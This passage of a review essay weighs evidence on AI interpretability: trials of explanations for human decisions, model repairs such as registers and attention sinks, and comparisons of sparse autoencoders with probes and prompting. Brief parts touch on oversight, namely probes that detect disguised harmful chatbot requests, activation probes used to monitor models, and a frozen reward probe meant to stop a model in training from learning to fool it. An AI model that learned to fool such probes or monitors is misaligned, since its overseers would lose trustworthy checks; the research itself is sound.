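The same mechanism can also make an explanation look useful when it isn't. Suppose the model is much better than the officer and is right in 40 of the 50 disagreements. If explanations raise both a and b by 20 percentage points, the officer gains eight correct decisions and loses two. Accuracy rises by six points, but the officer is no better at spotting the model's mistakes and would have been more accurate still by accepting all its answers.

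### Apartments, beer reviews and law-school questions

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. In the main comparison, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how much each fact added to the predicted price or only the prediction.

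In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at guessing what it would predict. They followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-fact black box, although they would have done better on typical apartments by accepting its predictions unchanged. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see that figure corrected the error less than people who couldn't.

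A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. The difference disappeared in the third, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, it returned among people who received no warning but was not significant among those told that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The model was the kind Rudin recommends, so a readable model does not guarantee that its users will catch its errors. But the participants were laypeople doing one task, and a judge who used the same rules every week might learn their weaknesses.

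Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all the earlier studies that had found a benefit, the model alone was more accurate than the person and model together. Anything that made people follow the model more often would therefore have improved the score. To avoid this, they chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good: judging whether reviews of beer and books were favourable, and answering questions from a law-school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people online and paid bonuses for accuracy. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, which is a stricter baseline than the answer alone.

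On beer reviews, the model alone was 84% accurate. People who saw its answer and confidence were 89% accurate, and those who also saw the influential words highlighted were 88% accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations gave no significant benefit on the other tasks either. They generally made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because the model's mistakes there were easy to spot. The quality of the explanations probably wasn't the problem, since even those written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy.

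*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Including explanations with the AI's output made no significant difference to either comparison. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

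### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Newer systems can discuss their explanations with the user, and this appears to make them more persuasive. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. The other groups could also consult either a dashboard of explanations or one of three chat interfaces, the most advanced of which ran on a language model.

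| | Advice only | Dashboard | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched when only the model was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when only they were right | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 63% |

This result is similar to the made-up loan officer example, except that accuracy stayed about the same instead of falling. People with explanations rated the system as more understandable and predictable, but their general trust in it did not change significantly. Those who used the language-model chat had a worse understanding of which facts influenced the model than those who used the other interfaces. The participants were members of the public, so professional loan officers might be better at resisting bad advice.

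Explanations improved people's accuracy in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on used-car prices. The 240 participants had help from a system that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. But the explanations made people follow the system more whether it was right or wrong, and didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

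The most encouraging trial, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each to diagnose. Some worked alone, and the rest saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

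However, making GPT-4 reason step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 80%, so some of the radiologists' gain may have come from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning and 90% with a bare diagnosis, and the benefit was no longer significant. That comparison discards many of the informative cases, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured the reasoning.

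Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to doctors catching GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25–31% of the time when they saw none. Those shown a list of five diagnoses did much worse, accepting a wrong first suggestion 63–80% of the time. The reasoning mostly made doctors more likely to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning itself, and it may not match how the model reached the diagnosis, so the trial provides little evidence about the value of examining a model's internals.

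Reviews of medical imaging report better results than these trials, but the improvements can't always be credited to explanations alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses and four reported no change. One of the improvements it cites, from 82.5% to 88.5%, came from AI assistance and explanations together.

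In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone report a new meta-analysis limited to generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the reviewing. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), but explanations were now associated with larger gains over unaided people (p = 0.002). This is a change from 2024, but the finding is exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Explanations could also increase the gains by persuading people to follow the AI, since people gained most from AI when it was better than they were.

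Explanations may be more useful when people also learn the correct answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 collection and found that only 10 of its 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. Without it, people who received explanations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). With it, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. People probably can't learn which explanations accompany mistakes if they never find out about the mistakes.

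None of those studies varied the feedback, so the pattern may have another cause. Bansal and colleagues gave their participants feedback after every answer. The participants outperformed both the model and unaided people, but they did just as well without explanations. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Explanations have raised users' accuracy in some recent trials, so the claim that users gain nothing is too strong. But much of the gain could come from people deferring more to a model that is usually right, and there is still little evidence that explanations help them recognise when it is wrong. Anyone who promotes explanations as a safeguard against a model's errors needs to show that users catch more of those errors when given explanations.

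### People these experiments leave out

The participants in all these experiments had to decide individual cases, usually within minutes. Developers look for faults in the model itself, and they can spend days on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with their three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They could see where the model would fail from the same numbers that distracted their participants. But Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

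A regulator may want to know whether a model relies on race or a proxy for it. The answer could justify banning the model even if explanations never improved the decisions people make with it.

Some people use explanations to contest a decision, not to predict anything. Lipton gives the example of a rejected loan applicant, who may want to make a stronger application next time or challenge a mistaken premise. American lenders already have to give reasons when they refuse credit. An explanation that leads an applicant to find a wrong income figure is useful, even if it would not have helped the bank's staff make a better decision.

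Such applicants can also misread explanations. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examines this problem for several common explanation methods, including one that identifies a small change to the application that would have reversed the model's decision. An applicant told that an extra $2,000 of income would have been enough might take this as a promise of approval next year, when the bank may be using a different model.

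## Has interpretability led to better models or new knowledge?

People who build models may care little whether explanations help loan officers or radiologists. They care most about the claim that interpretability has not enabled anyone to improve a model or learn something new about the world. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, and Potts says he could list a great many. But an improvement counts as a counterexample only if the developer would not have made the same change without the analysis.

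### The Bitter Lesson

Developers can improve a model without knowing why a change worked. They can try many changes, keep the ones that raise its score, and train the result on more data with more computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

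In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, dismaying researchers who had built human understanding of chess into their programs. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton grants that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but thinks that the gains then plateau and that it even holds back further progress. If interpretability follows this pattern, a researcher who finds a weakness in a network and designs a component to fix it will get a small gain, and a larger network will soon make the component unnecessary.

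Potts replies that changes inspired by interpretability don't have to be specialised. His example is positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens. Early transformers gave each position its own list of numbers, which worked poorly for texts longer than those in training. Later schemes focused on the distance between tokens, and he credits them with helping to make today's very long inputs possible. Scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough. But he says interpretability guided this research only "in a broad sense", and he names no discovery about a network's internals that led to it.

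His general point is still good. Sutton warns against building in what people know about chess or speech, and a finding about how a network uses its own memory is a different kind of knowledge. Sutton also accepts convolution, a human-chosen design in which an image network applies the same small filter everywhere. Orgad and colleagues add that some faults, including hallucination and vulnerability to adversarial inputs, persist or get worse as models grow, so developers can't count on scale to remove them. But if the Bitter Lesson is right, improvements based on insight should matter less in larger models, and the examples can test that prediction.

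### Two repairs to image networks

The oldest example on Potts's list concerns the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines what that network's filters responded to. Zeiler and Fergus picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse to get a picture of the pixels responsible.

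The pictures revealed two faults. Filters in the first layer responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to little in between. The second layer contained distortions because the first layer's filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7 and the step from four pixels to two. The network's five best guesses then missed the right label for 16.5% of images, down from 18.1%. A combination of several networks then achieved the best published result on that dataset.

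Anyone tuning the network might have varied the filter size and step without seeing the pictures. Zeiler and Fergus also enlarged the middle layers, though no fault in the pictures had prompted this, and the error fell further, to 16.0%. The network with the two repairs also had denser connections in its middle layers, so the repairs may not account for all of the first gain. The pictures were useful mainly because they narrowed the search when one training run took about 12 days.

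A second repair concerned image-generating networks, whose output often had a faint checkerboard pattern, especially in areas of strong colour. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the pattern to deconvolution, the operation these networks used to enlarge an image. Each point in the small image contributes to a square of pixels in the larger one. If the squares are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, every second pixel along a line falls in two squares and the others in only one. In two dimensions, some pixels fall in four times as many squares as others. Networks could learn weights that balance this out, but they rarely did so completely.

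Odena and colleagues resized the image first and then applied an ordinary convolution, which removed the checkerboards. They reported no gain on a benchmark, but the checkerboards had been an obvious fault in their images.

This was excellent debugging, but it is doubtful whether it was interpretability. The fault was visible in the output, and its cause could be worked out from the arithmetic of one layer. The pattern appeared even in networks with random weights, so explaining it did not require finding out what a trained network had learned. Researchers who sharpen low-resolution images were already using similar resizing methods, so someone would probably have tried one here before long.

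### From induction heads to new architectures

The induction circuit, which continues A B C A B with C, is the best candidate for a circuit that influenced the design of later models. A transformer's attention heads compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the memory they need grows with the text. State space models keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it at every token. They need less memory and computation for long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language than transformers.

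To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tests related to research on induction heads. In one, the model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must give the number that went with "a". Existing state space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer, H3, that could store earlier tokens and compare them with the current one. They ran the tests on two-layer models and then trained 12-layer models on web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

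| Model | Marker test | Pairs test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 reduced the gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4, which seems to support the diagnosis. Fu and colleagues also tried hybrids in which two layers used ordinary attention. The H3 hybrid reached 19.6, better than the transformer. A hybrid of the older Gated State Spaces design reached 19.8, although that design had failed the marker test almost completely without attention layers. A developer who knew nothing about induction heads would therefore have got nearly all of the benefit by mixing two kinds of layer.

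Other designs soon overtook H3. *Zoology* (2023) compared 17 language models and found that 82% of the remaining gap between attention and a family of more efficient designs came from the latter's weaker recall of information from earlier in the text. To address this, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues built a model called BASED (*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, 2024). It applies ordinary attention to a small window of recent tokens and uses linear attention, an approximation that needs less computation and has a fixed-size memory, for the whole text.

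In Arora and colleagues' tests of models with about 360 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 10.60, compared with 8.64 for Mamba, a newer state space model, and 8.39 for a transformer. At about 1.3 billion parameters, BASED generated text about 24 times as fast as the transformer and beat Mamba by 6.22 percentage points on tasks that depend on recall. It was still far behind the transformer on some of those tasks, scoring 24% to the transformer's 73% on one that involved extracting facts from documents. Arora and colleagues also proved that no model with a fixed-size memory can recall text perfectly once the text is long enough, so some of the trade-off between speed and recall is unavoidable.

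Orgad and colleagues credit induction heads with directly influencing Mamba as well, through Mamba's ability to select what to store. The emphasis on recall therefore outlasted the first design based on it. However, the 82% figure came from sorting the models' predictions, which requires no access to their internals.

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) confirm that linear attention does about as well as ordinary attention except on rare word pairs that have already appeared in the same text, where it still lags. But when they trained a single layer directly on recall, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. This complicates the diagnosis, because the layer had much more capacity than it learned to use in normal training, perhaps because such word pairs make up only 1.7% of tokens.

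They then changed the last fifth of training, repeating some sentences within the text and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context. This closed the gap on distant repetitions without changing the architecture, though it made general language modelling slightly worse. Better training alone may therefore fix part of the weakness that earlier researchers tried to fix with new components, which is closer to what Sutton would recommend.

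### Registers and attention sinks

Two other discoveries fit Potts's argument better, because the changes they inspired are simple and not specific to any task.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2, a strong image model, did surprisingly badly with a method that finds objects using a model's internal maps of the image. When they inspected the maps, they found that about 2% of tokens, mostly in plain background areas, had activations roughly ten times as large as the rest.

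Darcet and colleagues trained probes on both the unusual tokens and normal ones. The probes located a normal token's patch in the image 42% of the time, but an unusual token's patch only 23% of the time. But on a dataset of aircraft, a probe given a single unusual token identified the type of aircraft in 79% of images, compared with 17% for a normal token. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the network was discarding the contents of uninformative patches and using their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. They added a few blank tokens, called registers, for the network to use instead.

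Adding registers made the unusual tokens disappear. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but its score for finding objects in a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4. That task uses the internal maps directly, so it gained most from cleaning them up. But another model, OpenCLIP, got slightly worse at finding objects. A later reproduction, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), confirmed that registers remove the unusual tokens from a large DINOv2 model without reducing its accuracy.

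Registers also count against the Bitter Lesson's prediction. Of the six sizes of DINOv2 that Darcet and colleagues examined, only the three largest had the problem, so the fix became more useful with scale. Darcet and colleagues acknowledge that a 2020 paper had already added similar memory tokens to transformers for translation. Someone might have tried this on images, but the small gain on ImageNet would have given them little reason to keep it.

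Attention sinks are a similar phenomenon in language models. An attention head's weights over the tokens available to it must add up to 100%, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues plotted these weights in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) and found that most layers give a large share to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are.

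This explained a failure that made it hard to run language models on endless streams of text. To save memory, developers kept only the most recent tokens, but the model's predictions collapsed as soon as the first tokens were gone. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to the recent ones. Deleting the first token leaves the recent ones to share 100%, so each gets ten times its usual weight. Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5,158 when Xiao and colleagues kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when they kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

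The method was up to 22 times as fast as the only workable alternative, which recomputed the recent text for every new token. It does not help the model remember dropped text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports the explanation. In models of up to a billion parameters, no sinks formed when the attention weights did not have to add up to a fixed total.

A developer could have found this remedy by chance, since the collapse happened exactly when the first tokens disappeared. Xiao and colleagues report that someone else had already proposed a related change to attention, after researchers noticed extreme values that make models hard to compress. So the idea would probably have emerged soon anyway, but both routes to it began with someone examining a model's internals.

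### Rewards taken from activations

The most ambitious recent example uses activations as a training signal. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can easily check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Checking the facts in a long answer is harder, because a capable model has to search the web for each one. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check a sample of answers this way from a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, and then trained probes to predict the results from Gemma's activations.

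Some probes flag claims that are probably false. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and other probes score the result. That score was the main part of the training reward. The team ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, to make it harder for the model in training to learn to fool them. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini throughout would have cost an estimated $344,000.

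The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from corrections inserted into the answer as the model wrote it, and 35 came from those corrections making the rest of the answer more accurate. The same monitoring and corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31% in the original Gemma, without retraining. The probes improved the system's output, but most of the improvement depends on keeping them running after training.

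The activations did contain information that Gemma could not easily express in text. When Prasad and colleagues used the probes to pick the best of 256 attempted corrections, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded the attempts itself. However, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma was only given a prompt. Comparing the probes with a small text-only grader trained on the same labels would be fairer and would show how much of the benefit required using the activations. Gemini also judged the final results, so any consistent errors in its judgments could have affected both the training and the evaluation.

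Interpretability methods can also help developers choose training data. Orgad and colleagues describe a 2025 robotics project that used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. By finding demonstrations that made the robot worse, the researchers achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

### Would it have happened anyway?

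Orgad and colleagues define an action based on interpretability as a decision that people would not have made without it. This is the right standard for giving credit, but it's hard to apply because nobody can test whether a discovery would have happened without the analysis. The last column below is therefore a judgement.

| Improvement | What prompted it | Did it require a trained network's internals? | Would ordinary experimentation have found it? |
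|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller filters and steps | Pictures of what filters respond to | Yes | Probably, by tuning |
| No checkerboards | Flawed images and arithmetic | No | Probably |
| Positional encodings | Study of the old scheme's limits | Unclear | Unclear |
| H3 and BASED | The induction circuit and errors in recall | Partly | Hybrids probably, the specific layers less likely |
| Registers | Unusually large activations | Yes | Possibly, but with little reason to keep them |
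| Attention sinks | Plots of attention | Yes | Probably, but later |
| Rewards from activations | Probes for false claims | Yes | No, though another cheap grader might do as well |

How many of these count as successes for interpretability depends on the definition. Potts includes free-form analysis that relies partly on intuition, so all seven count. He also says that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. The sceptics' claim could hardly be true under such a broad definition, because developers nearly always look at how a model behaves before they change it. But a definition this broad also makes the successes poor evidence for any particular research programme. For example, fixing checkerboards is not a reason to fund work on circuits.

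Four of the seven cases clearly count as interpretability if the term means examining the internals of a trained network, and H3 and BASED partly count. If it means mechanistic interpretability, the induction circuit is the clearest case, and attention sinks arguably qualify because the researchers explained what the attention was for. None of the seven depended on a sparse autoencoder.

Citations have the same problem. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside interpretability that relied heavily on one of the field's ten most-cited papers. More than a third proposed new methods, which is good evidence that interpretability research gives people ideas. But the team's broad definition of interpretability again includes test sentences for stereotypes, and advances in architecture and pre-training appeared less often than work on bias and reasoning.

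Interpretability has improved some models. Registers are the clearest example, since researchers found something unexpected inside a network, tested an explanation and made a general change that worked. The claim that interpretability has had little to do with the largest advances in AI is much harder to refute than the claim that it has never improved a model. Most of the improvements above were repairs or savings, and ordinary tuning could have achieved several of them. Potts himself urges the field to "book some more concrete wins", and Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives for improving models.

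### Learning from what a model knows

Interpretability could be valuable even if it never improved a model, because it might reveal something the model has learned that people don't know. Some researchers compare this use of AI to a microscope, since the aim is to study what the model has learned from its data without letting it act.

Chess is a good place to look for new knowledge because programs play far better than any person. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schut and colleagues of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut's team found directions in its activations that represented concepts unfamiliar to human players. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters, who became better at solving positions that illustrated them.

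This is stronger evidence than a plausible label for a feature, since the players had to find good moves in positions they had not studied. But four people are too few to estimate how much others would benefit, and solving selected positions is easier than recognising when an idea applies in a real game. Players can also learn from a program by studying its games, without access to its activations. To find out what the analysis added, researchers would have to compare players who studied the chosen positions with others who spent the same time on AlphaZero's best games.

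In biology, researchers hope to find new signs of disease or new functions of genes in models trained on proteins, DNA or medical records. They have applied SAEs to protein models and found features that match known binding sites. Such a match suggests the method can find real biology, but it is not a discovery, because biologists already knew about the sites. A feature that matches nothing known could be a discovery or an accident of the data, and its label alone can't show which.

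Suppose a model detects a disease from blood samples, and one of its features responds to an unusual pattern in the DNA. The disease may cause the pattern, but if most of the patients came from one hospital, the way that hospital stores its samples could also cause it. The pattern would then be as misleading as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma.

Researchers can rule out some of these errors by checking whether the feature also appears in an untrained network and whether the pattern predicts the disease in patients from other hospitals. A pattern that passes both checks may still be correlated with the disease without causing it, so researchers have to intervene on the biology, in a laboratory or a clinical trial, before they base a treatment on the pattern. Most of the evidence then comes from that experiment, and interpretability deserves credit for suggesting it only if the usual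 statistical analysis of the same data would have missed the pattern.

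## Does interpretability beat simpler methods in direct comparison?

Instructing Claude to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer would probably have had much the same effect as amplifying the feature Anthropic found. To find that feature, Anthropic had to train an SAE on a great many activations, whereas anyone can write the instruction in a few seconds. The demonstration showed that steering can work, but someone choosing a tool also needs to know whether it works better than the simplest alternative.

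The fifth claim is that interpretability methods do not beat simpler ones. Since 2025, researchers have tested it more directly than any of the other claims, by giving both kinds of method the same task.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, draws two conclusions when a simple baseline matches an interpretability method. The first is that the task was easier than it looked, so the method's success is weaker evidence that the method works well. The second is that interpretability has an advantage on fewer tasks than people thought, which makes the field somewhat less important.

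### A failed prediction about harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to try SAEs on a task that people care about and that can be described without mentioning interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including disguised ones.

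Smith and colleagues trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with disguises that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations at one layer, while a sparse probe uses only a few SAE features. They expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar data and the sparse probe to generalise better to new data. A probe that uses thousands of numbers can fit accidental patterns in the training set. They hoped that a probe with only a few features, such as ones for violence or danger, would have to rely on what matters.

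The team measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar examples, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new data, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

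One cause was that the SAE's copy of the activations lost some information. A linear probe trained on the copy scored only about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. A copy can be very close to the original and still lack the information a probe uses. Suppose the activations are (3.2, 3.9), and the SAE can represent them only as a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). Its best copy is 5.04 times that direction, or (3.024, 4.032), which captures 99.8% of the squared length of the original. A probe that measures the direction (0.8, −0.6) outputs 0.22 on the original and 0 on the copy.

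Smith and colleagues could not say how much of the failure this explained. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not have won, because in his view the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, and this might be false. DeepMind's Nanda replied that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should be useful for tasks like this one. His reply is enough for the claim about simpler methods, because that claim concerns only whether the SAE helped.

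The SAE did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this before the main comparison, which also kept the ordinary probe from relying on punctuation. The published figures may therefore understate the SAE's contribution.

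After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. It suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though it did not call them useless.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A single task might be a bad fit for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They also looked for conditions that might favour SAEs: very little training data, a rare category, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

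They designed their main test around a practitioner who already has five standard ways to train a probe. The practitioner picks whichever does best on one set of held-out data and then measures its AUROC on another. Then the practitioner does it all again with SAE probes as extra options. The value of the SAE is

Δ = T(best of standard methods and SAE) − T(best of standard methods),

where T is the score on the final test data. This can be negative, because the option that looks best on the first held-out set may do worse on the second. The test also prevents a common kind of cheating, in which a researcher tries dozens of SAEs and reports whichever happened to do best on the final test.

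With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would have fallen slightly. SAE probes did not improve the average score when data were scarce or one category was rare. Wrong labels and changed test data make the practitioner's first held-out set unreliable, so here the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary one. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on changed data.

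For example, one feature seemed to represent living rooms. It detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it was active on the English words and not on the French ones. Its label was reasonable for the examples people had looked at, but too broad.

An Anthropic team had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why. That team's probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while most probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method for their SAE probes, the probes won on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that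 the researchers wanted SAEs to win and found promising results several times, but the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

As at DeepMind, the SAEs did better at exposing bad data. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature often conflicted with the labels and was usually right. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. An ordinary probe also exposed the errors, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the probe was trained on the wrong labels.

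Other comparisons have had mixed results. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one in which SAEs were worse than baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model, and another in which SAEs were better at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming) when few labelled examples were available. Smith and colleagues regard successes like the latter as rather niche.

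Whether these results count against interpretability as a whole depends on whether the winning method, a linear probe, counts as interpretability. A probe is a white-box method, and it takes little extra compute because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. DeepMind's team was surprised by how well it worked and expects companies to be able to use such probes to monitor their models. Marks, however, treats a probe as a baseline from outside interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it found. That seems right if interpretability means explanation, since a probe used this way explains nothing. But its score of 0.999 is still evidence that a model's activations contain information of practical use.

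### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of ways to control a model. Potts, who defends the field against its sceptics, co-wrote it. *AxBench* tests whether each method can detect a concept in a text and make a model include it in its answers, using 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE features. The models were the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

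For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that is full of the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores nothing, which is fair, since strong steering easily makes a model ramble.

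| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
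| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting was clearly the best method for steering, and its lead was wider on the larger of the two models. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score of ReFT-r1, the best method that works on activations, fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect the same pattern from the Bitter Lesson.

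For detection, simple white-box methods did slightly better than asking a language model whether the concept was present. But counting words did nearly as well, so most of the concepts must have been easy to recognise from the text's vocabulary. A test on such concepts can't show much about the value of using a model's internals.

The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, so much of its failure at detection came from poor labels. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. A direction that can be used to detect a concept is not necessarily one that the model uses to produce it.

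*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary research note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic (2026), describes a model that activated two features that both seemed to be about green when asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red". Suppressing the other, which turned out to matter for the colour codes used in web pages, did nothing. The researchers then asked a language model to pick out the effective feature from groups of three to five similar ones. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual information about each feature and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one influenced. The figures are rough because there were only ten groups, but they suggest that the usual labels are a poor guide to what a feature will do.

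In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They labelled SAE features by matching them with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. Steering with the best-matching features scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but still did worse than prompting.

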